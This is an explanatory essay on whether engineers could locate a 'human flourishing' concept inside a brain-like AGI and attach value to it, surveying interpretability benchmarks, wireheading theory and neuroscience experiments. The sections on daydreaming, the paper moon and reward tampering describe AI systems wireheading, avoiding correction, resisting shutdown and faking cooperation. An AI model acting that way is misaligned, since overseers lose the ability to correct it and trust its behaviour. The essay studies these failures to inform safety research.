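Engineers could also first list the network's concepts, then look for the right one. A sparse autoencoder can make such a list. It is a second, smaller network trained without labels to rebuild the first network's activity as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a dictionary of tens of thousands or more. Researchers, or more often another language model, then name each feature by looking at what activates it.

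Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with simpler ones in *AxBench*. They chose 500 concepts and generated 144 training examples for each, half with the concept and half without. They tested how well each method detected the concepts inside two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. They scored detection by the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They separately measured steering, which means changing the network's activity along a direction to bring the concept into its answers. Another language model graded those answers from 0 to 2.

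| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The simplest method did best at detection. The autoencoder did much better when the researchers chose its features using labelled examples, which suggests that many features were usable but badly named. Counting words, which requires no access to the network, came within 0.03 of the best score, even though the test included passages that used a related word in a different sense. A high detection score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that any method has found a concept rather than the words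 associated with it.

Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders using 113 sets of labelled text. Adding autoencoder features to a collection of ordinary methods brought no overall improvement, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. However, they also found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models recheck 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the feature did better than a probe trained on the original labels. A method that forms its categories without labels can't copy labelling mistakes, so it might help against the human simulator, although this was a single feature.

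It is less clear that autoencoders find the concepts a network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four rebuilt the data fairly well. They found the common features and missed the rare ones, so they may also miss a concept such as human flourishing, which most thoughts don't involve. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their features). High scores on the usual tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has learned the right features.

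Later work has improved the tools without removing this doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the topic tags that users had put on Stack Exchange forum posts. With these labels, steering worked about as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, but less well than asking the model in the prompt. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method that finds more consistent features when researchers repeat the training from a different random start and detects concepts about as well as the best autoencoders.

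Dictionary size also affects what counts as one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders may learn narrower, combined concepts as well as concepts that smaller ones missed. Byrnes thinks his plan needs a concept that is a single unit in the world model, not a thought assembled from several parts. A smaller autoencoder might show flourishing as a single unit, while a larger one might show separate features for flourishing families and flourishing cities. The engineers would have to decide which of these to value.

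For a plan that requires one chosen concept, the evidence favours contrasting labelled examples over searching a list of automatically named features. Autoencoders may still help find unwanted clues, such as the full stops, and suggest which contrasts to add.

### What carries over to video and action?

A brain-like AGI would learn from sights, sounds and its own actions as well as text. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the kind of input, and researchers already apply it to networks trained on video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses linear probes to look for the difference between physically possible and impossible events at each layer of two such networks. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) changes a video network's activity along concept directions while the network runs.

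A brain-like world model would learn by prediction, which may make its concepts easier to read. In an exploratory comparison, *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) used linear probes to recover the action taking place in a video. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. The probes scored 0.84 on V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting the missing parts of a video in its own internal code, and −1.16 on a network trained to compress and rebuild images. The paper's main conclusions do not rely on this comparison, and recognising a movement is far easier than recognising a good life.

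The plan is simplest if one fixed direction stands for flourishing in every situation, but this may not be the case in systems that act. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In its mathematical account, the direction needed to steer a physical quantity generally depends on the robot's current state. If abstract concepts behave this way too, engineers would need a rule that gives the right direction for each situation, and they would have to check the rule as well as the concept.

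Engineers also can't rely on connecting a language model to the video network and asking it what the network represents. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) warns that the language model can use its own knowledge of language to give fluent and accurate descriptions, even when the video network represents little of what is described.

None of these experiments looked for anything as abstract as human flourishing. The best evidence for abstract concepts comes from language models, which are trained largely on people's descriptions of such concepts. Byrnes's plan assumes that the AGI has also heard a lot of language, so it would partly share this advantage. Matched examples would still be harder to make for the AGI than for a language model, because filming the same town with and without flourishing is harder than changing one word in a sentence.

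### Checks on a candidate concept

Byrnes proposes studying when a candidate's units are active and what they connect to, in order to confirm the candidate before editing the value function. The experiments above suggest how strict those checks should be.

Engineers would first test the candidate on cases they had not used to find it. These cases have to differ in kind from the originals. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English. When they translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Testing on more random English sentences would not have exposed this. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* guards against the problem by holding back whole families of scenes instead of individual prompts.

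Even a varied test set can mislead if it comes from the same source as the training examples. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify a character's underlying emotion, including when the character was hiding it. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of their dialogues. Engineers looking for the concept of flourishing should likewise search everything the AGI has seen for whatever activates the candidate most, and read the results.

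Engineers can test whether the network uses the pattern with a causal intervention, in which they strengthen or weaken it and observe what changes. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, confirmed in a smaller open model that emotion vectors form, respond to emotions that the text doesn't name, and correlate with preferences. In a passive AGI, engineers could strengthen the candidate pattern and see what the system then predicts. If it predicts hearing someone say "human flourishing", the pattern represents the words rather than the concept.

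A pattern that is good for detecting a concept isn't always good for steering the model. The linear probe in *AxBench* was nearly the best detector but among the worst at steering, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and steering for deception. Byrnes's value function only has to detect the pattern, so weak steering would not rule out a candidate pattern. But we still wouldn't know whether the pattern is the system's own concept or only something that accompanies it.

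Tracing a candidate's connections could help to settle that. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which words each vector made more likely, including "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate". A concept of flourishing should have strong links to health, friendship and freedom from fear, while a pattern for the phrase should have stronger links to speech sounds and captions. Byrnes has also suggested training some 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, so that programmers can see roughly what a thought is about. Programmers could use these to see which other concepts become active along with the candidate. A pattern for what people would call flourishing would be the hardest to rule out this way, because it would share most of its links with flourishing itself. If the network keeps learning after engineers run these checks, they may have to find the concept again.

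## Would the system change the world or only its own thoughts?

Suppose engineers have found the concept of human flourishing in the system's world model and made the system want people to flourish. The system could try to make that happen, but it could also imagine people flourishing, or convince itself that they already are. How tempting those alternatives are depends on the design. In Byrnes's 2023 plan, engineers set the concept's value once, whereas in his 2022 version the system keeps receiving reward for thoughts that activate the concept.

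### Can daydreaming pay?

Suppose that, in the 2022 version, the Thought Assessor for flourishing activates at 0.9 when the system pictures a happy, healthy city and at 0.2 when it works out how to repair a village's water pump. Picturing the city produces 4.5 times as much reward, so the value function learns to prefer it. The repair might eventually lead to the sight of a thriving village, which could also score 0.9, but the system can get that score now by picturing a city, even if it doesn't believe the city exists.

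People get less reward from imagining something than from experiencing it because much of their reward depends on their senses. Imagining a slice of cake, for example, sends no taste signals to the brainstem. The 2022 version lacks this safeguard because it calculates reward from the thought itself.

A system that foresaw the danger of daydreaming might try to avoid it, as a person can refuse an addictive drug. But a person can refuse a drug without taking any, whereas a system rewarded for thoughts about flourishing would get some reward just by considering the daydream it wanted to avoid.

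A daydreaming AGI wouldn't necessarily be harmless either. If it expected its owners to switch it off for doing nothing useful, it would have a reason to stop them.

The 2023 plan gives no reward for daydreams, but a daydream could still appeal to the system, because Byrnes's weighted average scores an idle thought about flourishing above any practical plan. Byrnes's essay *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023) suggests how a pleasant thought might still lead to action. Someone who wants to eat a coconut but can't open it keeps the ending in mind, "and then the coconut will be open", and the appeal of that ending keeps them searching for a beginning that would make the whole story plausible.

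An AGI might similarly look for ways to bring about flourishing. This explains why it would keep planning, but not why it would carry out a dull first step instead of continuing to think about the outcome. To favor taking that step, the value function would have to score flourishing the system expects to happen above flourishing it only imagines, and the weighted average doesn't distinguish between the two.

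### The paper moon

In self-deception, unlike daydreaming, the system would end up with a false belief. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes imagines someone asking whether the AGI would alter itself to believe that people are flourishing when they aren't, or that "human flourishing" is another term for hydrogen. He replies that if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, the person who loves the moon would not alter their own mind to believe that it was a white paper circle taped to their ceiling.

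He argues that altering one's own mind is complicated enough to require a plan, which is a thought that the person judges by their current values. They foresee a future with no moon and a piece of paper on the ceiling, and by their current values the paper is not the moon. They would be perfectly content afterwards, but that isn't a reason to choose the plan unless they also value being content. An AGI that considered redefining flourishing as hydrogen would likewise foresee a lot of hydrogen and no more flourishing than before.

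The argument depends on the AGI having an accurate world model. The AGI has to predict that deceiving itself would leave everyone else's life unchanged. It also has to distinguish fiction from fact, or it would mistake a plan to film actors playing a happy family for a plan to make real families happy. This is why Byrnes suggested giving it a robot body for part of its training.

The argument also assumes that self-deception requires a plan, but people can deceive themselves without one. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes explains that learning by prediction keeps wishful thinking in check. Someone who would love to find their wallet full of cash opens it, sees that it isn't, and believes what they see. But wishes can still affect which evidence people look at. A person who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists, read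 the top 50 and avoid thinking too hard about what they are doing. Their world model then learns the belief from the stories.

The same bias affects how people check their own work. An engineer looking for faults in a design has to keep imagining that it will fail, which is unpleasant, so engineers tend to put off the search or stop early. An AGI with a favourite scheme for human flourishing might similarly neglect to check whether people were better off.

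Byrnes expects any practical AGI to have this weakness to some extent, because a system that can choose what to think about and learn from can also choose badly. He also expects a sufficiently smart one to realize that accurate beliefs are useful and develop habits that compensate. People develop such habits most easily when their mistakes have consequences for them. They rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would get wet, but often do about politics. Human flourishing could be more like politics for the AGI, because it might never face any consequences for wrongly believing that people on another continent were thriving.

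### Do people settle for the paper moon?

A commenter on the 2023 plan objected that humans "fail at this all the time". Some bodybuilders inject synthol, which makes their arms look bigger without adding muscle. People who value harmony in their social group often avoid arguments, which makes the underlying conflicts harder to resolve. The commenter explained that "you can't value what you can't perceive", so someone who knows the moon only as a white circle overhead would be satisfied with a white paper circle.

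The commenter added that judging plans by present values can protect a shallow value as well as a good one. Someone who tells the owner of the paper circle that it isn't the moon is asking the owner to give up something easy to protect and worry about a huge rock far out of reach, which is a bad deal by the owner's present values.

Byrnes replied that the objection combined three different failures:

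- Engineers might attach value to the wrong concept, such as someone saying "human flourishing" in a video.
- A system with both short-term and long-term preferences might act on the short-term ones and regret it later.
- A system with good long-term preferences might fail to satisfy them out of ignorance or confusion.

Byrnes accepted that an AGI built to his plan could fail in any of these ways, but he didn't think the first had a human counterpart. If a bodybuilder wants giant, odd-looking arms, synthol gives him what he wants, even if others find it unwise. Byrnes thought the example of peace and harmony was at least partly a conflict between short-term and long-term preferences. He also denied that people can value only what they perceive, since he could care about creatures too far away for him ever to observe.

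The commenter answered that the point was about telling things apart, not seeing them. Someone who can't distinguish a genuine smile from a forced one can care only about the shape of the lips. The commenter also thought the three failures overlap. For example, someone who enjoys a burrito and then spends four hours in the bathroom has put the short term first, predicted badly and valued the wrong thing.

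They also disagreed about how people outgrow shallow wants, such as when a child eats too many sweets, feels sick and stops wanting so many. The commenter thought the child had learned what serves her body, while Byrnes thought her brainstem had sent a negative reward that changed her value function. His 2023 plan deliberately leaves out continuing corrections of this kind, so an AGI that started out with the equivalent of a paper moon would get no negative reward to change what it wanted. Byrnes is wary of relying on later corrections anyway, because an AGI might feel awful about wiping out humanity only after it had done so.

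Byrnes's argument is a reason to expect that a system won't knowingly exchange a good concept for a poor one, but it doesn't help if the concept was poor to begin with. If engineers had attached value to "a person watching this would call it flourishing", a convincing staged scene would count as much as real flourishing, and the AGI would reject plans to change that standard.

### Agents that judge plans by their current goals

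Researchers had already studied self-deception in machines as part of a problem they call wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brain through an electrode. The rats became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep. An AI trained by reward could do something similar by taking control of whatever issues the reward.

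In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed agents that don't try to maximise reward. Let h be a possible history, meaning everything an agent observes and does, and let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent takes action a. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

Σₕ P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

Dewey replaced the rewards with a utility function U, which scores the history directly:

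Σₕ P(h | a) × U(h)

Such an agent gains nothing by seizing the source of its rewards, unless U favours histories in which it does so. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski explains that an agent predicting its reward has an incentive to hack the system that supplies it, whereas an agent that assesses future plans with its current utility function doesn't care what that function will output later. Byrnes's moon-lover also judges plans this way.

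Dewey's "value learners" start out unsure which utility function is right and learn from experience. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to the customer's home or workplace. The drone should change its goal when it learns where the customer is. The agent therefore scores each possible history by the utility functions it would then consider likely:

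Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

The agent follows fixed rules about which observations count as evidence for which utility function, so it can't make a goal correct just by tampering with the memory that stores it.

### What the reward-tampering analysis protects

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways an agent can cheat. It can change its reward function or block corrections to it, or it can feed the unchanged function false information.

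They illustrated the first with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on switches that change the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The researchers worked out what an ideal agent of each kind would do:

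| How the agent judges plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive, whatever the reward function is by then | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current reward function, knowing that a changed function would change its later choices | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring the effect of a changed function on its later choices | Doesn't avoid the user or use the switches, and gathers diamonds after the correction |
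| By the reward function the user intends, which it tries to learn | Goes straight to the user if it knows the correction is trustworthy, then gathers diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is a formal version of the commenter's objection. It avoids correction to keep its mistaken reward function. The researchers count this as tampering too, although the agent doesn't use the switches to make reward easier to get. An AGI built to the 2023 plan would probably behave like this if it thought ahead about changes to its own values, resisting correction as well as wireheading. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't resist correction, but only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function doesn't affect the outside world directly. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

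Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information. In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only four squares and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and it earns the most by covering its whole view with them and then walking to the goal. Researchers call a device that falsifies an agent's observations a "delusion box". Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that reinforcement-learning agents would choose to use one. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* reports that its example agents did not delude themselves when their utility depended on a model of the world.

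Everitt and colleagues explained why this can work. They considered rewards based on an agent's beliefs, meaning what it has inferred from everything it has seen and done. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures could remove them later, and it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict what it would then see. It therefore knows that the goal area is empty, so a belief-based system gives no reward for the pictures.

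This result supports Byrnes's argument about the paper moon as long as the value function scores what the AGI expects to be true. It does not rule out daydreaming in the 2022 version, because that design also rewards thoughts the system knows are imaginary. Engineers could try to reward only beliefs about how people are actually doing, but in addition to the readout for the concept, they would need one that distinguishes believing from imagining.

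If a reward function based on the agent's beliefs interprets some of them incorrectly, the agent may seek out those beliefs. Training a model to predict observations also does little to make it represent things that no observation could reveal, which might include misery that people hide successfully.

Further learning can also change how the agent encodes its beliefs. Suppose the code (0.9, 0.1) means the agent is 90% sure that people are flourishing and 10% sure that they aren't. If learning swaps the two positions, a reward function that still uses the old code would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this could have a reason to stop its world model from changing.

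## Has reward been attached to a learned concept in a brain or a network?

Byrnes's plan assumes that engineers can make a concept attractive to a system by intervening inside it, without giving it the experience that would normally make the concept attractive. Neuroscientists have done something close to this in sleeping mice. They rewarded activity in a brain cell that represents a place, and the mice went to that place when they woke. Other researchers have rewarded patterns of brain activity in people, moved the target of a small maze-solving network, and trained a language model with signals read from inside a copy of it.

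No one in these experiments wrote a new score into a value function, which the 2023 version of the plan requires. The maze researchers changed the network's activity but not its learned connections. The others supplied a reward when a chosen pattern was active and then relied on ordinary learning, which is closer to Byrnes's 2022 version.

### Reversing the value of a memory

In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) made a frightening memory attractive to mice and an attractive one frightening. In these mice, brain cells that were active during an experience then produced a light-sensitive protein, unless an antibiotic in the food blocked it. The researchers removed the antibiotic before one experience and restored it afterwards, which tagged the cells involved in that experience. Later, they used light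 from an optical fibre to make the tagged cells fire again.

In some mice, the tagged cells were in a part of the hippocampus that represents an event's surroundings. In others, they were in the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in both fear and reward. On day 3, each mouse, all of them male, either received four electric shocks in a chamber or spent two hours with a female. On day 5, it explored a box in which entering one end turned on the light. Mice avoided that end if the light reactivated a memory of the shocks and preferred it if the light reactivated a memory of the female.

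On day 7, the researchers switched on the tagged cells during the opposite experience. For example, a mouse with a tagged memory of shocks spent 12 minutes with two females while the light kept those cells firing. Two days later, the researchers put the mouse back in the box.

| Tagged cells | Original experience | Experience on day 7, with the light on | Mice | Effect of the light on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
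| Hippocampus | Shocks | Females | 16 | Attraction |
| Hippocampus | Female | Shocks | 17 | Avoidance |
| Amygdala | Shocks | Females | 19 | No attraction |
| Amygdala | Female | Shocks | 30 | No avoidance |

In other groups that took the same test on both days, the original response weakened in the hippocampal mice but not in the amygdala mice. Hippocampal mice that received the light on day 7 without females or shocks kept their original response, so the light alone didn't cause the reversal.

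Redondo and colleagues suggest that individual amygdala cells are wired to drive either fear or reward, while the hippocampal cells can connect to both kinds. To check this, they switched on the tagged hippocampal cells and looked at which amygdala cells became active. After the reversal, fewer of the amygdala cells from the original experience responded, although the total number of active amygdala cells was about the same. The hippocampal cells had apparently gained connections to new amygdala cells. They had also kept some of the old ones, since the original amygdala cells still responded more often than chance would predict.

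This fits Byrnes's distinction between a concept and the value that another part of the brain assigns to it. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, describes similar evidence from another part of the hippocampus, where the activity representing a stimulus stayed stable when conditioning reversed the stimulus's value. Concepts and values may not be so separate everywhere. Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, reported that hippocampal cells keep good and bad memories apart. If an AGI's world model mixed concepts with their values in this way, engineers would find it harder to change one without changing the other.

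The new value also affected behaviour when no light was on. On day 11, the researchers returned mice to the chamber for the first time since they had received shocks there eight days earlier. Those whose hippocampal memory had been paired with females froze less than before. They also spent more time sniffing, which the researchers took as a sign of attraction. The sights and smells of the chamber were evidently enough to bring back the memory with its new value. The researchers did not follow the mice beyond this test, which took place four days after the pairing.

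An existing value could also interfere with new learning. When the researchers reactivated a pleasant memory while giving a mouse shocks, the mouse froze less than control mice, at the time and when it returned to the chamber four days later.

These mice did experience real reward, because they met real females. The researchers chose which memory would gain value from that experience. The concept was also very concrete, since it was a memory of one event in one place.

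### Rewarding a place during sleep

*Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells* (De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues, 2015) came closer to adding value without the corresponding experience. A place cell is a hippocampal cell that fires when an animal is in a particular place. It also fires during sleep, when the animal is somewhere else, so the researchers could reward activity representing that place while the mouse slept in its home cage.

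Researchers picked one place cell in each of five mice. During an hour of sleep, a computer detected the cell's firing and within two milliseconds stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that mice will work to have stimulated. Each mouse received an average of 567 stimulations in slow-wave sleep and 11 in REM sleep. The stimulation did not wake them.

After waking, all five mice increased their time in the cell's preferred place four- to fivefold and reached it sooner than before. They started each one-minute trial from a different point outside that place, so repeating a fixed series of turns would not have worked. Nobody had ever rewarded them for going there. The result matches the prediction from Byrnes's moon example that once a representation has value, an animal can use what it already knows about the world to pursue it.

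The reward was necessary. Two other mice did not find the stimulation rewarding, and neither developed a preference. Among all seven, those that worked hardest for the stimulation when awake tended to show the largest preference after sleep (a correlation of 0.85). *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020) adds evidence that place cells help guide behaviour as well as reflect where an animal is.

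The preference was clear in the first two trials, but by the third and fourth the mice's behaviour no longer differed significantly from their earlier behaviour. This looks like extinction, the weakening of a learned preference when the expected reward doesn't come, although the researchers caution that their statistics can't prove a decline. An AGI that kept learning might similarly come to value flourishing less if pursuing it brought no reward.

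The sample was also small and heavily selected. The researchers implanted electrodes in 40 mice and excluded 24 because they couldn't find a suitable cell or detect its firing reliably. They did not assign mice to conditions at random, and they knew each mouse's condition when they analysed the data. The large effect makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a blinded replication would be more convincing.

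A place is much simpler than human flourishing, because it stays where it is and a mouse can tell when it has arrived. *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions* (Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that hippocampal patterns can at least control something more general than a place. The researchers trained mice to follow different decision rules in different contexts. When they reactivated the cells tagged in one context, the mice applied that context's rules instead of making one fixed movement. However, the experiment did not give the rules themselves any value.

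### Rewarding brain patterns in people

Researchers can also reward people for producing a particular pattern of brain activity. In decoded neurofeedback, a program called a decoder first learns to recognise the pattern that appears when someone looks at a certain thing. The person then lies in a brain scanner, without that thing in view, and uses any mental strategy they like to try to make a disc on a screen grow. The disc grows when their brain activity resembles the pattern, though they aren't told this, and a bigger disc earns them more money.

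Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, used this method with 17 healthy people. Their decoder used activity in the visual cortex to classify whether someone was seeing red or green stripes, with 72% accuracy. They taught the participants to fear both colours by pairing them with electric shocks, then rewarded the activity pattern for one colour in three daily sessions. The decoder's average estimate of the probability that this pattern was present was 50% (chance) on the first day, 59% on the second and 57% on the third.

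The next day, the participants saw both colours again. Sweating is a standard sign of fear, and the rewarded colour produced less of it, along with a weaker response in the amygdala. When asked which colour the researchers had targeted, the participants did no better than chance. During the training sessions, activity in part of the striatum had carried information about the rewarded pattern. Byrnes places the brain's value function mostly in the striatum, but this correlation doesn't show that the striatum was learning a value for the colour.

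*Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to existing fears, such as those of spiders or snakes. The researchers built the decoders using brain scans from other people. The participants and these other people viewed a large set of pictures of animals and objects, so the researchers could work out how patterns in one brain corresponded to patterns in another. After the training, the feared animals produced weaker bodily and amygdala responses, but the participants reported as much fear as before.

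*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested people with diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. A computer chose one phobia to treat and another for comparison, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers assigned 23 people to one, three or five sessions but could analyse the main result for only 18, not the 30 they had planned.

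The amygdala response fell by 0.60 for the treated phobia and 0.43 for the comparison phobia on the scale the researchers used (p = 0.033 for the difference). The response to the treated phobia had been higher on average to begin with, though not significantly, and the two responses were almost the same afterwards. The larger reduction is therefore modest evidence of an effect specific to the treated phobia. As the researchers had predicted, the participants' reported fear didn't change. The researchers did not test how participants behaved around real animals or whether the effect lasted.

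It is also unclear whether reward caused the reductions. People often become less afraid of something after encountering it repeatedly without harm, which is how exposure therapy works. Decoded neurofeedback might work the same way, by repeatedly activating the brain's representation of a spider while nothing bad happens. In that case, the money would matter only because it got people to produce the pattern.

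Koizumi and colleagues favoured an explanation based on reward. Exposure therapy normally involves the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but in their experiment the people whose fear fell most showed less involvement of that region. But Chiba, Ide and colleagues (2025) report in *PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure* that a mathematical model of exposure fitted earlier neurofeedback data better than a model of pairing with reward, although they call the comparison inconclusive. They plan to compare the two explanations in a trial with 58 women who have post-traumatic stress disorder after violence by men. Each woman will receive both real and control training, six months apart, and they will check whether any benefit lasts two months.

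Even if reward did cause the reductions in fear, they don't show that people became attracted to what they had feared. Redondo's mice moved towards the thing that brought back the changed memory, whereas these studies mostly measured automatic responses to pictures. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement*, a larger follow-on project, is designed to measure whether people approach or avoid the animals they fear, and to check for effects four weeks later. The trial-listing site Syfrah (2024) lists a start in September 2024 and an expected end of 30 September 2026.

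The most useful result for Byrnes's plan is that the researchers located the representation of an animal in someone's brain with help from data on other brains. If engineers trained several AGIs with similar world models, they might likewise use one to help locate a concept in another. "Spider" is also a more general concept than a single place, since it covers many different spiders, but unlike flourishing, it has a typical appearance.

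### Moving a target inside a maze-solving network

In artificial networks, researchers can change internal activity exactly and observe the result. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if it had learned two goals.

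About halfway through the network, 128 grids of numbers represent the maze. The researchers found 11 that tracked the location of the cheese. To test these grids, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

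They then changed a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a large positive value at a chosen point on one grid. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated a score for the direct route to each target from the probabilities p of its n moves:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The score is a kind of average probability per move, so long and short routes can be compared. Across small mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over ten moves, a score of 0.695 gives about twice the chance of following the direct route without a mistake (2.6% against 1.3%), although the network could make a detour and still arrive.

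Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. An AGI might similarly represent flourishing in several places, and engineers who edited the connections from only one of them could leave some of the AGI's old behaviour intact. Targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner were also harder to reach. This competing tendency to head for the corner supports Byrnes's suggestion of lowering the AGI's other values as well as raising one.

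The experiment isn't a close precedent for Byrnes's plan. The edit resembles a false belief about where the cheese is more than a new desire, because the network still seemed to be looking for cheese. A closer test would make it seek a different object it already recognised. The effect also lasted only while the researchers kept changing the network's activity, since they didn't alter any learned connections. Like the mouse experiments, this one concerned a location.

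### Using a language model's features as a reward

The language-model experiment involves a more abstract concept, whether a correction really fixes a false statement. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this concept to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

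The researchers gave the model questions that call for long factual answers. One probe found the factual claims in each answer, and another estimated which were false. The model then had to decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct each suspect claim, and respond accordingly. Further probes judged the withdrawals and corrections. The researchers had trained these probes to match the verdicts of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

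The judgement made by the probe became the main part of the reward. It was multiplied by scores for whether the response was readable and on topic:

reward = readability × relevance × probe score

The probes read the activity of an unchanging copy of the original model as it processed the new response, not the activity of the model in training. This differs from Byrnes's 2022 version, in which a Thought Assessor reads the AGI's own thoughts. A model trained in Goodfire's way gets no reward for imagining a good correction without writing it. Because the copy never changes, engineers also don't have to find the concept in it again. The disadvantage is that a model that came to know much more during training would still be scored using the original model's understanding.

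After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Much of this came from outside the trained model's ordinary behaviour:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals dealt with existing false claims | 13 |

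The result also depended on generating 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to help choose one. Adding the monitoring to the original model, which had none of this training, and inserting the corrections into its answers achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

The 10 points are the most relevant to Byrnes's plan. Training rewarded the model for dealing with claims that the probes had flagged, yet it also made fewer false claims when writing normally. Its answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed. The reward therefore affected behaviour beyond the rewarded task, though only modestly and on similar questions. The change is stored in the model's connections, so it doesn't need continual editing, but the researchers did not test whether it would survive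 training for some other goal.

The probes were also better than Gemma at choosing among 256 of its responses. When the researchers used Gemma's own ratings, given in words, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower. This suggests that the network contained useful information that was missing from its ratings. However, the comparison was uneven, because the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma's ratings didn't draw on them. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check everything.

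Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent mistakes it made could have affected both the training and the evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this. Good labels would be much harder to obtain for human flourishing, because people can't look up whether a community is flourishing, as they often can with a date or a name.

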